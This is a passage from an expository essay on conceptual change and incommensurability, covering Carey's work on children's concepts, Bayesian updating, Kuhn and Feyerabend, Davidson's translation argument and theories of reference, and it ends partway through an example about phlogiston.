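# Conceptual change and incommensurability: when a change of mind is a change of concepts and not of credence

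## Beliefs, concepts and degrees of belief

Conceptual change is a change in the concepts from which people form their beliefs, not in how firmly they hold beliefs they could already form. In 1962 the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend argued that some successive scientific theories are incommensurable, meaning roughly that nobody can fully state either theory in the terms of the other. The psychologist Susan Carey later argued that children undergo the same kind of change, in some cases between the ages of four and ten. Both claims fit poorly with a popular account of rational belief, in which changing one's mind means raising or lowering a probability.

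*Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* (Carey, 1988) gives a small example of the difficulty, which Carey learned of from a letter. She had claimed in a talk that preschool children's concepts of animal and baby differ from those of adults. Barbara Dosher doubted this and asked her four-year-old son whether pigeons have baby pigeons. He said sure, and that dogs have baby dogs, cows have baby cows and cats have baby cats. When she asked about worms, he thought for a long time and said no, "worms have short worms."

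The boy could explain the difference between a baby and a short worm. Babies, he said, are small, helpless versions of bigger creatures and need the bigger ones to look after them. Baby birds cannot fly, so their parents have to bring them worms. Baby cats and dogs cannot walk and have their eyes closed, and baby people can do almost nothing. But worms do so little at any size that a small one can hardly do less than a big one. When his mother pressed him, he allowed that people could call short worms babies if they liked, but said that small rocks might then just as well be called baby rocks.

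Khalidi (1998), in *Incommensurability in cognitive guise*, prefers the plainer reading, that this boy has the ordinary adult concept of baby rather than a different one. He also has two false beliefs, that worms do not have babies and that a baby can do much less than its elders. Carey (2000), in *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, takes the opposite view of such remarks. She argues that when preschool children insist that cars are alive, they are saying something true, because the concept they express with "alive" is not the adult one.

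Carey concedes that the worm story alone fits either reading. The remark about rocks perhaps favors her reading, because people who disagree about how to classify something often tell each other that they can have it whichever way they like, which people who disagree about a fact do not usually do. But a single secondhand remark by a four-year-old is weak evidence.

### Concepts and conceptions

A concept is a unit of thought, roughly what a single word such as "animal", "heat", "weight" or "alive" expresses. Concepts combine into propositions, which a person can believe or doubt, such as the proposition that all animals die. Someone who lacks the concept of an animal can still have opinions about cats and pigeons, but cannot believe or disbelieve that all animals die.

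A conception is what someone believes about the things that fall under a concept. Two parents may disagree about whether babies should sleep on their backs, how much they understand, and when they should start on solid food. Their conceptions of babies differ, but nobody would suppose that their concepts do, since they are plainly arguing about the same thing. Some beliefs, however, seem to help fix the concept itself. If a person thought that babies were a kind of furniture, it would be hard to maintain that the belief was about babies at all. Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, writes that psychologists still have to say which parts of a mental representation help to fix its meaning and which are simply beliefs about the things represented. In the boy's case, the question is whether helplessness belongs to his conception, which would make him wrong about worms, or helps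 to fix the concept, in which case he is right about worms but is talking about something slightly different from his mother.

Philosophers also disagree about what a concept is, which matters here. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, list three main candidates: symbols in the mind, abilities (such as the ability to tell cats from other things and draw inferences about them), and abstract objects, the meanings that words express. Most cognitive scientists, including Carey, assume that concepts are symbols in the mind. Symbols in two minds can resemble each other more or less closely, which suits her view that conceptual differences come in degrees, with incommensurable systems at the far end. Khalidi treats concepts as something an interpreter ascribes to make sense of a speaker. An interpreter either uses the word "baby" to report the boy's thought or does not, so for Khalidi two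 people either share a concept or don't.

Khalidi gives another argument that two people either share a concept fully or do not share it at all. Adults think that worms have babies and the boy thinks that they do not, which looks like a disagreement. If their concepts only partly overlap, then they only partly disagree, and there is no logic of partial contradiction for working out what follows. This is a difficulty for the view that concepts overlap by degrees. It does not show that the boy shares the adult concept, because ordinary logic would apply just as well if he did not share it at all.

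### Credence and Bayes' rule

The same question arises for degrees of belief. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1, so someone who is 80 per cent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Bayesian epistemology is the study of how credences ought to fit together and how they ought to change. It starts from a hypothesis space, a set of possibilities of which exactly one must be true, and a person spreads credence over these possibilities.

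The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a simple form of the probability axioms for a finite hypothesis space. No credence is negative, the credences in all the possibilities add up to 1, and the credence in any broader proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities that would make it true.

One traditional argument for these rules appeals to betting. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, which add up to more than 1. If credences set the prices people will pay, this person will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will win, so the person will have paid $105 to collect $100.

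Bayes' rule relates the credence in a hypothesis H, given some evidence E, to three other credences:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

The arithmetic so far covers only the credences a person has at one time. Conditionalization is a rule for changing them. After a person learns E and nothing else, their new credence in H should equal their old credence in H given E.

Suppose a gardener finds some small, worm-like creatures in a compost heap. She considers three hypotheses: they are the young of the large earthworms in the same heap, full-grown worms of a smaller species, or insect larvae. She keeps a few in a jar for a month, and they double in length. The table shows her credences before and after that month, using invented numbers.

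| Hypothesis | Credence before | Chance of doubling if true | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young of the large earthworms | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Full-grown, smaller species | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Insect larvae | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The products add up to 0.50, which was her credence, before she looked, that the creatures would double in length. Dividing each product by 0.50 gives the last column. One can also picture the update as a deletion. Before the month was out, she had six possibilities, since each of the three hypotheses could be true with or without doubling. After seeing the result, she removes the three without doubling, which held half of her credence, and multiplies her credence in each of the other three by two, so their proportions to one another stay the same.

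### What the update takes for granted

The gardener's evidence changed her credences considerably, but it did not supply the propositions in the table. She had all three hypotheses before she filled the jar. She also already had a credence above zero that the creatures would double in length, since otherwise the last step would divide by zero. And she had an opinion about how likely doubling was under each hypothesis, which she could hardly have had without understanding both the hypothesis and what doubling meant.

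The formal theory shares this feature with the example. De Canson's *Why Subjectivism?* defines a person's credence function over the set of propositions that the person entertains. The set already includes the negation of every member and every "or" combination of members, so recombining them with "and", "or" and "not" adds no new proposition. Conditionalization changes the numbers attached to the propositions in the set, but it does not add any either.

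A proposition outside the set has no credence, which differs from having a credence of zero. Someone with zero credence in a hypothesis has considered it and ruled it out, and conditionalization will never raise that credence, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Conditionalization can't be applied at all to a hypothesis in which someone has no credence, because there is no prior value to update.

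The first row of the table requires the concept of offspring, meaning the young of a kind, whether or not they are helpless. If Khalidi is right, the boy's table has that row with a low credence in it, and a month of watching worms grow (or some frank talk about where they come from) could raise it. If Carey is right, his table lacks that row. He may watch short worms turn into long ones and become very sure that short worms grow, but his credence in the adult hypothesis won't rise because he doesn't yet have one, not even a low one. Carey accepts that learning in general is a kind of hypothesis testing, but she argues that in cases like this the learner cannot at first state the hypotheses that need testing.

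None of this shows that Bayes' rule is wrong. The rule covers how to update credences in the possibilities under consideration, but it doesn't cover how they came to be considered. The formal theory hardly mentions concepts, since it identifies a proposition with the set of possibilities in which it is true. A defender might also insist that the adult hypothesis was in the boy's hypothesis space all along, unused, but that claim about four-year-olds needs its own evidence.

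### Four changes that look alike

At four the boy denied that worms have babies. Suppose that at ten he says, without hesitation, that they do. An observer who knew only these two statements could not tell which of several different things had happened in between.

He may have changed a credence. On this reading, he always understood the claim as adults do, gave it a low credence, and raised that credence when he learned more about worms. The gardener changed his mind in the same way, and conditionalization describes this kind of change well.

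Or he may have learned a new word for a concept he already had. Suppose someone who has always called a certain large earthworm a nightcrawler learns that other people call it a dew worm. She gains a belief about English, but her beliefs about the worm don't change. Likewise, the boy may have had the concept of offspring at four without knowing that adults also use "baby" for it. Khalidi makes a similar suggestion about preschoolers who say that the sun is alive. They may be using "alive" for the concept that adults express with "active". Experimenters who rely on children's answers therefore risk mistaking a difference in words for a difference in concepts.

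A third possibility is that he added a concept and kept the old ones. Carey's example is a two-year-old who does not distinguish collies, German shepherds, cocker spaniels and poodles. The child who later learns the breeds can think new thoughts, but the concept of a dog may work as it did before. Credences carry over fairly easily in this case. A child who was 90 per cent sure that the animal behind the fence was a dog now has to divide that 0.9 among the breeds. Conditionalization does not determine how to divide it, but the shares should still add up to 0.9. Likewise, the boy may have kept his concept of a small, helpless creature and acquired a separate concept of offspring.

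The last possibility is that a whole set of concepts has been reorganised. In Ptolemy's astronomy, the sun was a planet, the earth was not, and planets went round the earth. In Copernicus's, the earth is a planet and the sun is not. The statement that planets orbit the sun is correct for a Copernican but makes no sense in Ptolemy's vocabulary, where it would mean that the sun, among other bodies, goes round itself. A Ptolemaic astronomer therefore had no existing credence in the Copernican claim to raise, and no broader claim that included it, as the claim that an animal is a dog includes the claim that it is a collie. Carey believes that the boy's change is of this sort. In her account, children first think that being small and helpless is what makes something a baby, and later see these traits as consequences of its being an offspring. Their concepts of animal, death and life change at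 the same time because each depends on the others.

Telling these four possibilities apart requires tests of how the child uses the whole group of concepts, and a single sentence from him is not enough. The difference matters most for the reorganised set, since Kuhn had this kind of change in mind when he called theories incommensurable.

### Where the word comes from

Kuhn borrowed the term "incommensurability" from Greek geometry. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Commensurable and incommensurable magnitudes*, two magnitudes of the same kind, such as two lengths, have a common measure when some third magnitude of that kind goes a whole number of times into each. For example, 3 centimetres goes five times into 15 centimetres and seven times into 21 centimetres. The side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure. If some length went m times into the side and n times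 into the diagonal, Pythagoras's theorem would make n² equal to 2m². That is impossible in whole numbers because n² contains the factor 2 an even number of times and 2m² contains it an odd number of times.

Euclid defined magnitudes with no common measure as *asymmetra* in Book X of the *Elements*. *Incommensurability, Incomparability, Irrationality* points out that "incommensurable" is an exact counterpart of the Greek word. Two such lengths can still be compared. The diagonal of a square, for example, is a little over 41 per cent longer than its side. Kuhn wanted the metaphor to keep this feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* records that he repeatedly insisted that incommensurable theories can be compared.

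## What Kuhn and Feyerabend meant by incommensurability

Kuhn came to the idea of incommensurability while trying to understand Aristotle. In the summer of 1947, as a graduate student in physics at Harvard, he was preparing lectures on the origins of seventeenth-century mechanics. He wanted to know how much mechanics Aristotle and his followers had understood, and how much they had left for Galileo and Newton to discover. Wray's *What Did Aristotle Teach Kuhn?* recounts that at first they seemed to Kuhn to have known very little, and much of what they wrote seemed simply wrong. Kuhn could accept that Aristotle had made mistakes, but he found it hard to believe that they were so blatant, or that people had taken them seriously for centuries.

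Kuhn later recalled that he was sitting at his desk with Aristotle's *Physics* open when the passages suddenly fitted together. He had misunderstood them partly because of the word "motion", the usual translation of the Greek *kinesis*, which he had taken to mean a change of position, as a modern physicist would. Aristotle used *kinesis* for change in general, which includes a stone falling and a child growing up, as well as shrinking, changes of quality, and coming into being and passing away.

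Other odd passages then made sense too. Aristotle thought of a body as neutral matter with qualities imposed on it, and he counted the body's position among those qualities. A falling stone therefore changes in one of its qualities, much as the child does. An empty place would be a quality that belonged to no matter, so his denial that a void can exist was closer to a definition than to a mistaken empirical claim.

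Kuhn first published this story at any length in 1977, thirty years after the event, and it is evidence mainly about how he came to his view. It shows that a reader can sometimes remove apparent nonsense from a text by giving its words older meanings, but not that those meanings can't be expressed in modern English. Kuhn succeeded in explaining them in English, and the philosopher Donald Davidson based one of his objections on that success.

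Kuhn was also not the first to describe scientific ideas as incommensurable. Ludwik Fleck, a bacteriologist who also wrote about how scientific communities think, used the German word *inkommensurabel* in 1927 for the difference between medical thinking, which deals with irregular phenomena such as illness, and thinking in sciences that deal with uniform ones. In 1935 he applied it to an old concept of disease and the newer concept that had replaced it, though not as a fully adequate substitute. Kuhn came across Fleck's book around 1950 and acknowledged a deep debt to it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fleck thought meanings shift gradually all the time, whereas Kuhn thought that most research leaves them roughly unchanged and that occasional revolutions change them a great deal.

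### Kuhn's thesis in 1962

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the framework of theory, methods and model solutions within which a scientific community works. In the chapter *The Nature and Necessity of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he defined a revolution as an episode in which scientists replace an older paradigm, in whole or in part, with an incompatible new one. He called the old and new paradigms incommensurable, meaning that they differ in their problems and standards, in their concepts, and in the world in which the scientists work.

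Newton's theory of gravity illustrates the difference in problems and standards. Followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any theory of mechanics to explain why pieces of matter attract each other. Newton's did not, so many of them rejected it. Once physicists accepted the theory, they stopped treating the question as a proper one for science, until general relativity supplied an answer. The two sides could have agreed on every prediction and still disagreed about whether Newton had left out something essential.

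To illustrate the difference in concepts, Sankey's *Incommensurability* (2006) quotes Kuhn's remarks on Einstein. Kuhn described space, time, matter and force as strands of one web, which physicists had to shift and lay down again as a whole. They could not make the change by correcting one belief at a time while these words kept their Newtonian meanings.

The claim about worlds caused the most trouble. Kuhn wrote that an Aristotelian saw a weight falling under constraint where a Newtonian saw a pendulum, and that Joseph Priestley saw "dephlogisticated air" where Antoine Lavoisier saw oxygen. He concluded that scientists with competing paradigms practise their trades in different worlds, in a sense he admitted he could not explain further. Some readers took him to mean that theories create the world, a reading he later rejected. Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, insists that people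 find the world already in place, that their wishes do not affect it, and that it can provide decisive evidence against their hypotheses. The claim about concepts does not depend on the claim about worlds, since Priestley could have lacked the concept of oxygen while breathing the same air as Lavoisier.

Philosophers now usually separate the other two differences. Methodological incommensurability is the lack of shared standards that would settle which theory is better. Kuhn came to think that scientists share some values, such as accuracy and simplicity, but can reasonably weigh them differently. Taxonomic incommensurability is a mismatch between two systems of kinds, so that some statements in one system have no exact counterpart in the other. Unlike a difference in standards alone, a difference in kinds may prevent two scientists from forming the same propositions.

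### Feyerabend's narrower thesis

Feyerabend's version concerned only concepts, but he drew stronger conclusions from it. His *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* attacked two standard accounts of how theories relate. Ernest Nagel held that a new theory can absorb an older one when scientists can deduce the older theory's laws from the new one. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim similarly treated explanation as a kind of deduction. But a deduction works only if the words keep their meanings throughout. For example, we can't deduce from "banks lend money" and "the Thames has two banks" that the Thames has two lenders, because "banks" means something different in each sentence.

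Feyerabend argued that scientific revolutions break this condition, because even the words scientists use to report observations get their meaning from theories. One of his examples is the sentence "The ball fell down." On an Aristotelian theory, it means that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place, while on Newton's it means that gravity pulled the ball towards the earth's center of mass. Feyerabend held that if one theory predicts that the ball will fall and the other predicts that it won't, the predictions don't contradict each other, because "fall" has a different meaning in each. He called such theories deductively disjoint, meaning that nobody can deduce either theory from the other, and no prediction of one can logically agree or conflict with any prediction of the other.

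Feyerabend limited the thesis to very general theories, which scientists cannot test just by inspecting instances, as they might test "All ravens are black" by looking at ravens. He did not count the change from Ptolemy to Copernicus, a standard example for Kuhn, because a theory of the planets is not general enough. Looking back after twenty years, Kuhn wrote in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* that he had used the term more broadly than Feyerabend, but that Feyerabend had made more sweeping claims for the phenomenon.

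If, as the thesis implies, no statement of one theory can conflict with any statement of the other, it is hard to see why the two are rivals or why anyone has to choose between them. Feyerabend answered that they are incompatible about what exists. In classical mechanics, for example, a body has an absolute mass, whereas in relativity it has a rest mass and a relative mass, and the two accounts cannot both be true. But Sankey, in *Incommensurability and Theory Change*, replies that such an incompatibility ought to appear as a conflict between sentences, and that sentences can conflict only if they share some meaning. This seems right, and it counts against the idea that every term changes its meaning, but much less against the view that only some terms do.

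Feyerabend thought experiments could still help scientists choose between such theories. His main example was Brownian motion, the constant jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Scientists had long known about it without treating it as a refutation of classical thermodynamics, which described heat without reference to atoms. Einstein then used the kinetic theory, in which heat is the motion of molecules, to predict the statistical pattern of the jitter, and Jean Perrin confirmed the prediction. Scientists could see that the jitter counted against the older theory only once they had the rival theory.

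The example is hard to explain with a simple account of updating, because the importance of the evidence depended on a hypothesis that scientists had not yet thought of. It is weaker evidence for a change of meaning, because people often miss the significance of a fact until someone suggests another explanation for it, even when the words keep their old meanings.

### Kinds, lexicons and the no-overlap principle

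Over the next three decades Kuhn narrowed his thesis until it concerned only concepts, much like Feyerabend's original thesis. The new version begins with kind terms, which he identified roughly as nouns that can take "a" or "an", such as "dog" or "planet", and nouns for substances, such as "gold".

People learn most kind terms in groups. A child cannot fully learn what counts as a liquid without also learning what counts as a solid or a gas. Kuhn called such a group of terms a contrast set. Students learn other terms together by applying a law. For example, they learn "force", "mass" and "weight" by working through problems with Newton's laws of motion and Hooke's law for springs.

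Kuhn called a community's kind terms and the relations between them its lexicon. People in the community can share the structure of a lexicon even if they recognise the same kinds by different features. One birdwatcher may recognise swans by their necks and another by their calls, but they share a structure if they both treat swans and ducks as separate kinds of bird and sort the same birds into each.

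Under the no-overlap principle, two kinds in one lexicon may share members only if one kind includes the other. All dogs are animals, but no dog is also a cat, and no gold ring is also a silver ring. The principle holds because people expect things of one kind to behave in similar ways, and if something belonged to two separate kinds, their expectations about it might conflict. When European naturalists first examined a platypus, which has fur and a duck-like bill and lays eggs but feeds its young on milk, they had to redraw part of their classification rather than just add a word to it.

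Kuhn's 1990 statement of the principle covers kinds made by nature, craft and society alike, and in that form it looks too strong. Some dogs are pets, others are not, and some pets are goldfish, yet English speakers use both "dog" and "pet" without difficulty. The principle is more plausible for kinds that are alternatives within one classification, such as dogs and cats, and Kuhn's argument about planets requires it only for kinds of that sort.

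Kuhn also changed how he described truth. He suggested first asking whether a scientific statement is a candidate for being true or false at all, which depends on the lexicon. If it is, one can then ask whether the evidence supports it, using more or less the normal rules. In terms of probability, the lexicon determines which propositions a person can have credences in, and the evidence determines what those credences should be.

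Kuhn took an example from the linguist John Lyons. French has no exact equivalent of "The cat sat on the mat", because French speakers divide floor coverings differently, into *tapis*, *paillasson*, *carpette* and so on. They can truthfully describe any particular cat on any particular mat, but no single French sentence is true in exactly the cases where the English one is. Joining the French words with "or" would not produce such a sentence, because *tapis* also applies to carpets.

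### The planets before and after Copernicus

Astronomers before and after Copernicus divided up the sky differently, just as the English and the French divide up floors differently. The table shows how Ptolemaic astronomers and later Copernicans classified four bodies.

| Body | Ptolemaic kind | Copernican kind |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | Planet | Star |
| Moon | Planet | Satellite |
| Earth | Not a planet, but the body at the center | Planet |
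| Mars | Planet | Planet |

Both kinds of planet include Mars, but each also has members that the other lacks, so the two kinds overlap and neither contains the other.

Suppose a Ptolemaic astronomer tries to keep his old kind and add the Copernican one under a new name, say "c-planet". Mars is now both a planet and a c-planet, which breaks the no-overlap principle and gives him conflicting expectations. He expects Mars, as a planet, to be the same sort of thing as the sun and to travel around a motionless earth, but as a c-planet it is the same sort of thing as the earth, and both should travel around the sun. He could keep "planet" as a historical label for the seven bodies on the old list, but he would have to stop using it to predict how they move. The new kind would then have replaced the old one in his astronomy, even if the old word survived. A child who learns to tell collies from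 poodles has no such problem, since both are still dogs.

He could list the c-planets as Mercury, Venus, the earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. The list picks out the right bodies, but it can't replace the kind because it gives no way to classify a new body. When William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, an astronomer with the Copernican kind knew what to look for in its motion to decide whether it was a seventh planet.

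The gap between the two astronomers is still smaller than the word "incommensurable" might suggest. By Kuhn's own test, "the earth" and "the sun" are names of single bodies, not kind terms, so the no-overlap principle doesn't prevent a Ptolemaic astronomer from understanding the claim that the earth travels around the sun, or from giving it a low credence. The same is true of the claim that Mars does. The only such claim he can't understand is the general one about planets, in the Copernican sense of the word. He also has no reason to expect that learning about the motion of Mars will teach him anything about the motion of the earth.

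A Ptolemaic and a Copernican astronomer can also use the same sentence but differ over what counts as evidence for it. An example is "planets travel around the earth". The Ptolemaic astronomer classes the moon as a planet, so observing the moon going around the earth supports the sentence. The Copernican doesn't class the moon as a planet, so the same observation has no bearing on the sentence.

### Comparing and understanding

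Kuhn insisted that scientists can still compare the two theories. Both predict where Mars will appear in the sky on a given night, and an astronomer can check which prediction is closer. Kuhn called the incommensurability local because only a small group of terms changes meaning, and the terms for those positions are outside that group. Scientists can't compare the theories statement by statement, but they can ask which one solves more of their problems. Kuhn also thought that lexicons must overlap in major ways, because otherwise the members of a community could never evaluate a theory that required them to change their lexicon.

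Kuhn thought that people on one side could understand the other. A historian can learn Aristotle's lexicon roughly as an English speaker learns French. In Kuhn's view, the historian then becomes bilingual, but not a translator. Bilinguals can think in either system, but they must remember which one they are using, because a sentence that makes sense in one may mislead people who use the other.

### Where the account ended

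Kuhn spent his last years on a book meant to set all this out properly, but died in 1996 before finishing it. The surviving chapters appeared in *The Last Writings of Thomas S. Kuhn* (2022), under his working title, *The Plurality of Worlds*. Mladenović (2022) reports in the *Editor's Introduction* that Kuhn planned nine chapters, completed drafts of five and left a sixth unfinished. The last three, for which only sparse notes exist, were to contain his theories of meaning and knowledge and explain how scientific change can be rational.

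The finished chapters do show some changes of direction. Kuhn turned to experiments on infants and children to find out how people acquire concepts. He also came to think that revolutions look sudden and complete only from a great historical distance. Scientists in the middle of one share the same training and difficulties, so they can always understand their opponents, and they change their views in small steps that they can justify to one another. This is a considerable retreat from his 1962 view that supporters of rival paradigms talk past each other.

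Scholars disagree about how much of the original thesis survived. Steven Shapin, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, described Kuhn's road to it as largely "a long walk back". McDowell (2025) argues that the taxonomic account did not weaken the earlier ideas, because the thesis had been local from the start. This is most plausible for the claim about concepts, since many of Kuhn's early examples, such as "element" and "compound", already involved small groups of related terms. It is harder to apply to the rest of the 1962 thesis, because by the time of the taxonomic account Kuhn had stopped using "incommensurability" for differences in problems and standards.

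Kuhn had particular trouble with the concept of truth. He rejected the idea that science aims at statements that correspond to a mind-independent world, and he promised a replacement in the ninth chapter. Mladenović suspects that this difficulty was one of the main reasons he never wrote the last part. She thinks he needed only an account of how members of a scientific community use the words "true" and "false", not a new theory of truth.

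Kuhn's account of kinds also had a gap. He had begun to separate terms such as "swan", which people learn by contrast with "duck", from what he called singletons, terms such as "force" and "mass" that have no contrast set and no place in a hierarchy of kinds. Students learn what "force" means in Newton's physics partly by learning that force equals mass times acceleration. Mladenović reports that Kuhn regarded singletons as the main places where incommensurability arises between distant periods of mature science, and that he sometimes wrote that the no-overlap principle applies to them too. In other notes he seems to have doubted whether it applies to all of them. If it does not, the argument that works for "planet" does not explain why a physicist could not keep Newton's concept of mass and add Einstein's beside it, and Kuhn left no finished argument to replace it.

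## Translation, interpretation and reference

Donald Davidson thought that Kuhn's success in explaining Aristotle's physics to modern readers in modern English counted against him. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson called Kuhn "brilliant at saying what things were like before the revolution" but pointed out that he did so in the language of people who live after it. Hilary Putnam was blunter in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), calling it incoherent to say that Galileo's notions are incommensurable with ours and then to describe them at length.

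Sankey (1990), in *In defence of untranslatability*, reconstructs the argument that Davidson and Putnam share. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If an old theory is incommensurable with ours, nobody can translate some of its statements into our language.
2. Historians who defend incommensurability give examples of such statements and explain in English what they mean.
3. To explain in English what a statement means is to translate it into English.
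4. So these historians have translated the very statements they call untranslatable.

Kuhn could hardly deny that he used examples, so he had to reject the third step.

Davidson also argued that we could never have grounds for believing in a completely untranslatable language, even one that nobody tried to describe. Suppose explorers hear strangers making noises at one another. To treat the noises as speech, the explorers must credit the strangers with beliefs and intentions as detailed as the things people say. But they can hardly credit anyone with a belief such as that perseverance keeps honor bright unless they can translate the words. If translation fails completely, the failure is as good evidence that the noises are not speech as that they are speech in an untranslatable language.

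Davidson considers whether a long chain of small differences could add up to a language that we cannot translate. He imagines that we can translate Saturnian into English and that Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but that nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He replies that we would have to rely on a Saturnian's word that he was translating, and we would then start to wonder whether we had understood him.

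Davidson knew that he could not just define a language as something we can translate, so he looked for another test. One idea is that a language organises the world. He answers that organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and that we can tell someone has arranged things differently only if we can pick out the same things. Another idea is that a language, or the theory people state in it, fits experience. Davidson thinks a theory that fitted all possible experience would simply be true, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable. He doubts that we understand "true" in such a case. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth to yield, for every sentence of a language, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The last three words translate the German, and we could not complete such a statement for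 an untranslatable sentence.

Sankey finds gaps in these arguments. People recognise codes before they break them, and travellers recognise the local speech as a language before they understand it. Scholars cannot read Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, but they have good reason to think it records a language. A theory can also fit the evidence and still be false. A linguist who had learned an alien language by living among its speakers might notice that they attach a certain word to a sentence exactly when they are willing to assert the sentence itself. The linguist would then have good reason to think the word meant "true", even if he or she could not translate the sentences into English.

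These replies seem right, but Kuhn did not really need them, because his mature thesis concerns a small group of terms within languages that otherwise translate well. Priestley and Lavoisier could both ask for a candle and a glass jar, and neither had reason to doubt that the other was speaking a language. Davidson himself allows that we can make sense of breakdowns in translation "when they are local enough".

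### Learning a language without translating it

In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn uses "translation" narrowly, to mean replacing words almost mechanically with the help of a manual. The manual lists which words of one language can replace which words of another, in a given context, without making a true statement false. Professional translators, by contrast, often have several possible renderings, none of which captures the whole sentence, and must decide what to preserve. Kuhn thinks the same is true of anyone who puts an old scientific text into modern terms.

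A person can understand a language without translating it into their own. Kuhn's bilingual historian understands Aristotle by having learned his terms, not by translating them. Feyerabend made the same point in reply to Putnam: we can learn a language from scratch, as a child does. Sankey adds that if people could understand a language only by translating it into one they already knew, nobody could learn a first language. Carey uses this point to explain how psychologists can describe children's concepts in adult English. In her view, the psychologist learns the child's language and then teaches it to the reader.

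Sankey argues that a historian can teach Aristotle's terms in English without bringing back the contradiction, because English contains many smaller vocabularies. Medieval writers, for example, used "impetus" for a power that a thrower gives to a stone and that keeps the stone moving. A historian can explain this in ordinary English, but nobody can define impetus in the vocabulary of Newton's mechanics, in which a stone needs nothing to keep it moving at a steady speed in a straight line. Translation fails between the two theories, and the historian describes that failure in language that belongs to neither.

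This answers the charge of incoherence, but it leaves a much weaker thesis than many readers found in Kuhn's 1962 book. A critic may ask why, if English can hold both vocabularies, a modern physicist can't just add the old terms to the new ones. Kuhn replies that people can, provided they keep the two sets apart, as his bilinguals do. He compares the added terms to "grue", which philosophers apply to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. We can define "grue", but we don't use it to predict the color of the next emerald. Kuhn concedes in a note that the comparison is imperfect, because we can translate between "grue" and the ordinary color words.

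The rule about keeping the terms apart also looks too strict. Lavoisier had to use his opponents' word in a sentence of his own to tell them that phlogiston did not exist. Kuhn can still defend a claim about how people come to understand such sentences. Students who learn "force" from examples and laws, rather than from a definition, learn what the word means and facts about the world at the same time. Someone who has learned both vocabularies can have credences in the claims of both theories.

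The distinction between learning and translating does not answer Davidson's other argument, which is aimed at partial failures of translation. Suppose a ketch sails by and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both are two-masted sailing boats, but the smaller mast stands in a different place.) Your friend may have misjudged the position of the mast, or may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably decide that he uses the word differently. Davidson argues that we can interpret people only by assuming that they are right about most things, and that we then have some choice about whether to explain the remaining oddities by their beliefs or by their words. He thinks no general principle or evidence can force the decision.

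Sankey objects that we should not assume an old scientific theory is mostly true, since many have been badly wrong. His point about theories is fair, but it does not show how to tell a strange concept from a false belief. We face that problem with both the boy who said that worms have short worms and the friend with the yawl.

### Different concepts of the same things

Other critics accept that scientists on either side of a revolution may have different concepts, but deny that this stops anyone from comparing their theories. Sankey traces this response to Israel Scheffler's *Science and Subjectivity* (1967). Scheffler used the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between a term's sense, roughly the way it presents something, and its reference, the thing it picks out. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense but both refer to Venus. If one person says the morning star has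 a moon and another says the evening star has none, they can't both be right, even if neither knows they are talking about the same planet.

Two theories can conflict even if their terms differ in sense, as long as the terms refer to the same things. Feyerabend would then not have to say that rival theories never contradict each other. But Scheffler showed only that reference can stay the same when sense changes, and sometimes reference changes too. For example, "planet" applied to the sun before Copernicus but not afterwards.

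In the 1970s, the causal theory of reference seemed to make reference more stable. According to Saul Kripke and Putnam, someone first attaches a name to a sample, and later speakers inherit the reference through a chain of use, whatever they believe about the thing. For example, people used the word "gold" long before anyone had heard of atomic numbers, but apart from impurities and forgeries, they were referring to the element with atomic number 79.

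Kuhn accepts this account of gold but argues that it fails for "water" as chemists used it. Putnam had said that in 1750 the word already applied to all and only H₂O. But ice and steam are also H₂O, and chemists in 1750 did not count them as water because they considered water essentially liquid. They did not reorganise their classification to let one chemical substance be solid, liquid or gas until the 1780s. We can say that the older word referred to liquid H₂O, but then we need two properties to identify the kind, and must again ask which properties are essential. Kuhn concludes that scientists repeatedly attach names to samples, and sometimes have to redo a whole group of names together. He admits that the everyday word "water" has behaved much more like "gold". *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* allows that the reference of such words can change, but finds no conclusive proof that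 a change of theory changes it.

The causal theory also has trouble with words that refer to nothing. If "phlogiston" named whatever caused what chemists observed when they burned wood, the word could hardly fail to refer. A theory that relies only on descriptions has the reverse problem. Hao explains in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that such a theory cannot account for terms that keep referring after scientists change their theories. To handle both kinds of case, a theory probably has to use samples as well as descriptions.

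### Dephlogisticated air

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that scientists have several ways of fixing what a term refers to, including definitions, descriptions and similarity to examples, and that they assume all these ways pick out the same thing. A later theory may show that they pick out different things, or that some pick out nothing, so Kitcher asks what a term refers to each time it is used.

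His main example comes from eighteenth-century chemistry. Many chemists believed that a burning body gives off a substance called phlogiston, and that a candle in a closed jar goes out once the air can absorb no more of it. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated a red powder, which we call mercuric oxide, and collected a gas in which candles burned unusually well. He concluded that this was air with its phlogiston removed, which could therefore absorb a great deal more, and he called it dephlogisticated air. In modern terms, the uses of the two expressions come out like this:

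| Expression | What fixes its reference | What it picks out |
|---|---|---|
| "Phlogiston" | The definition: the substance given off in burning | Nothing |
| "Dephlogisticated air" | The description: air with its phlogiston removed | Nothing |
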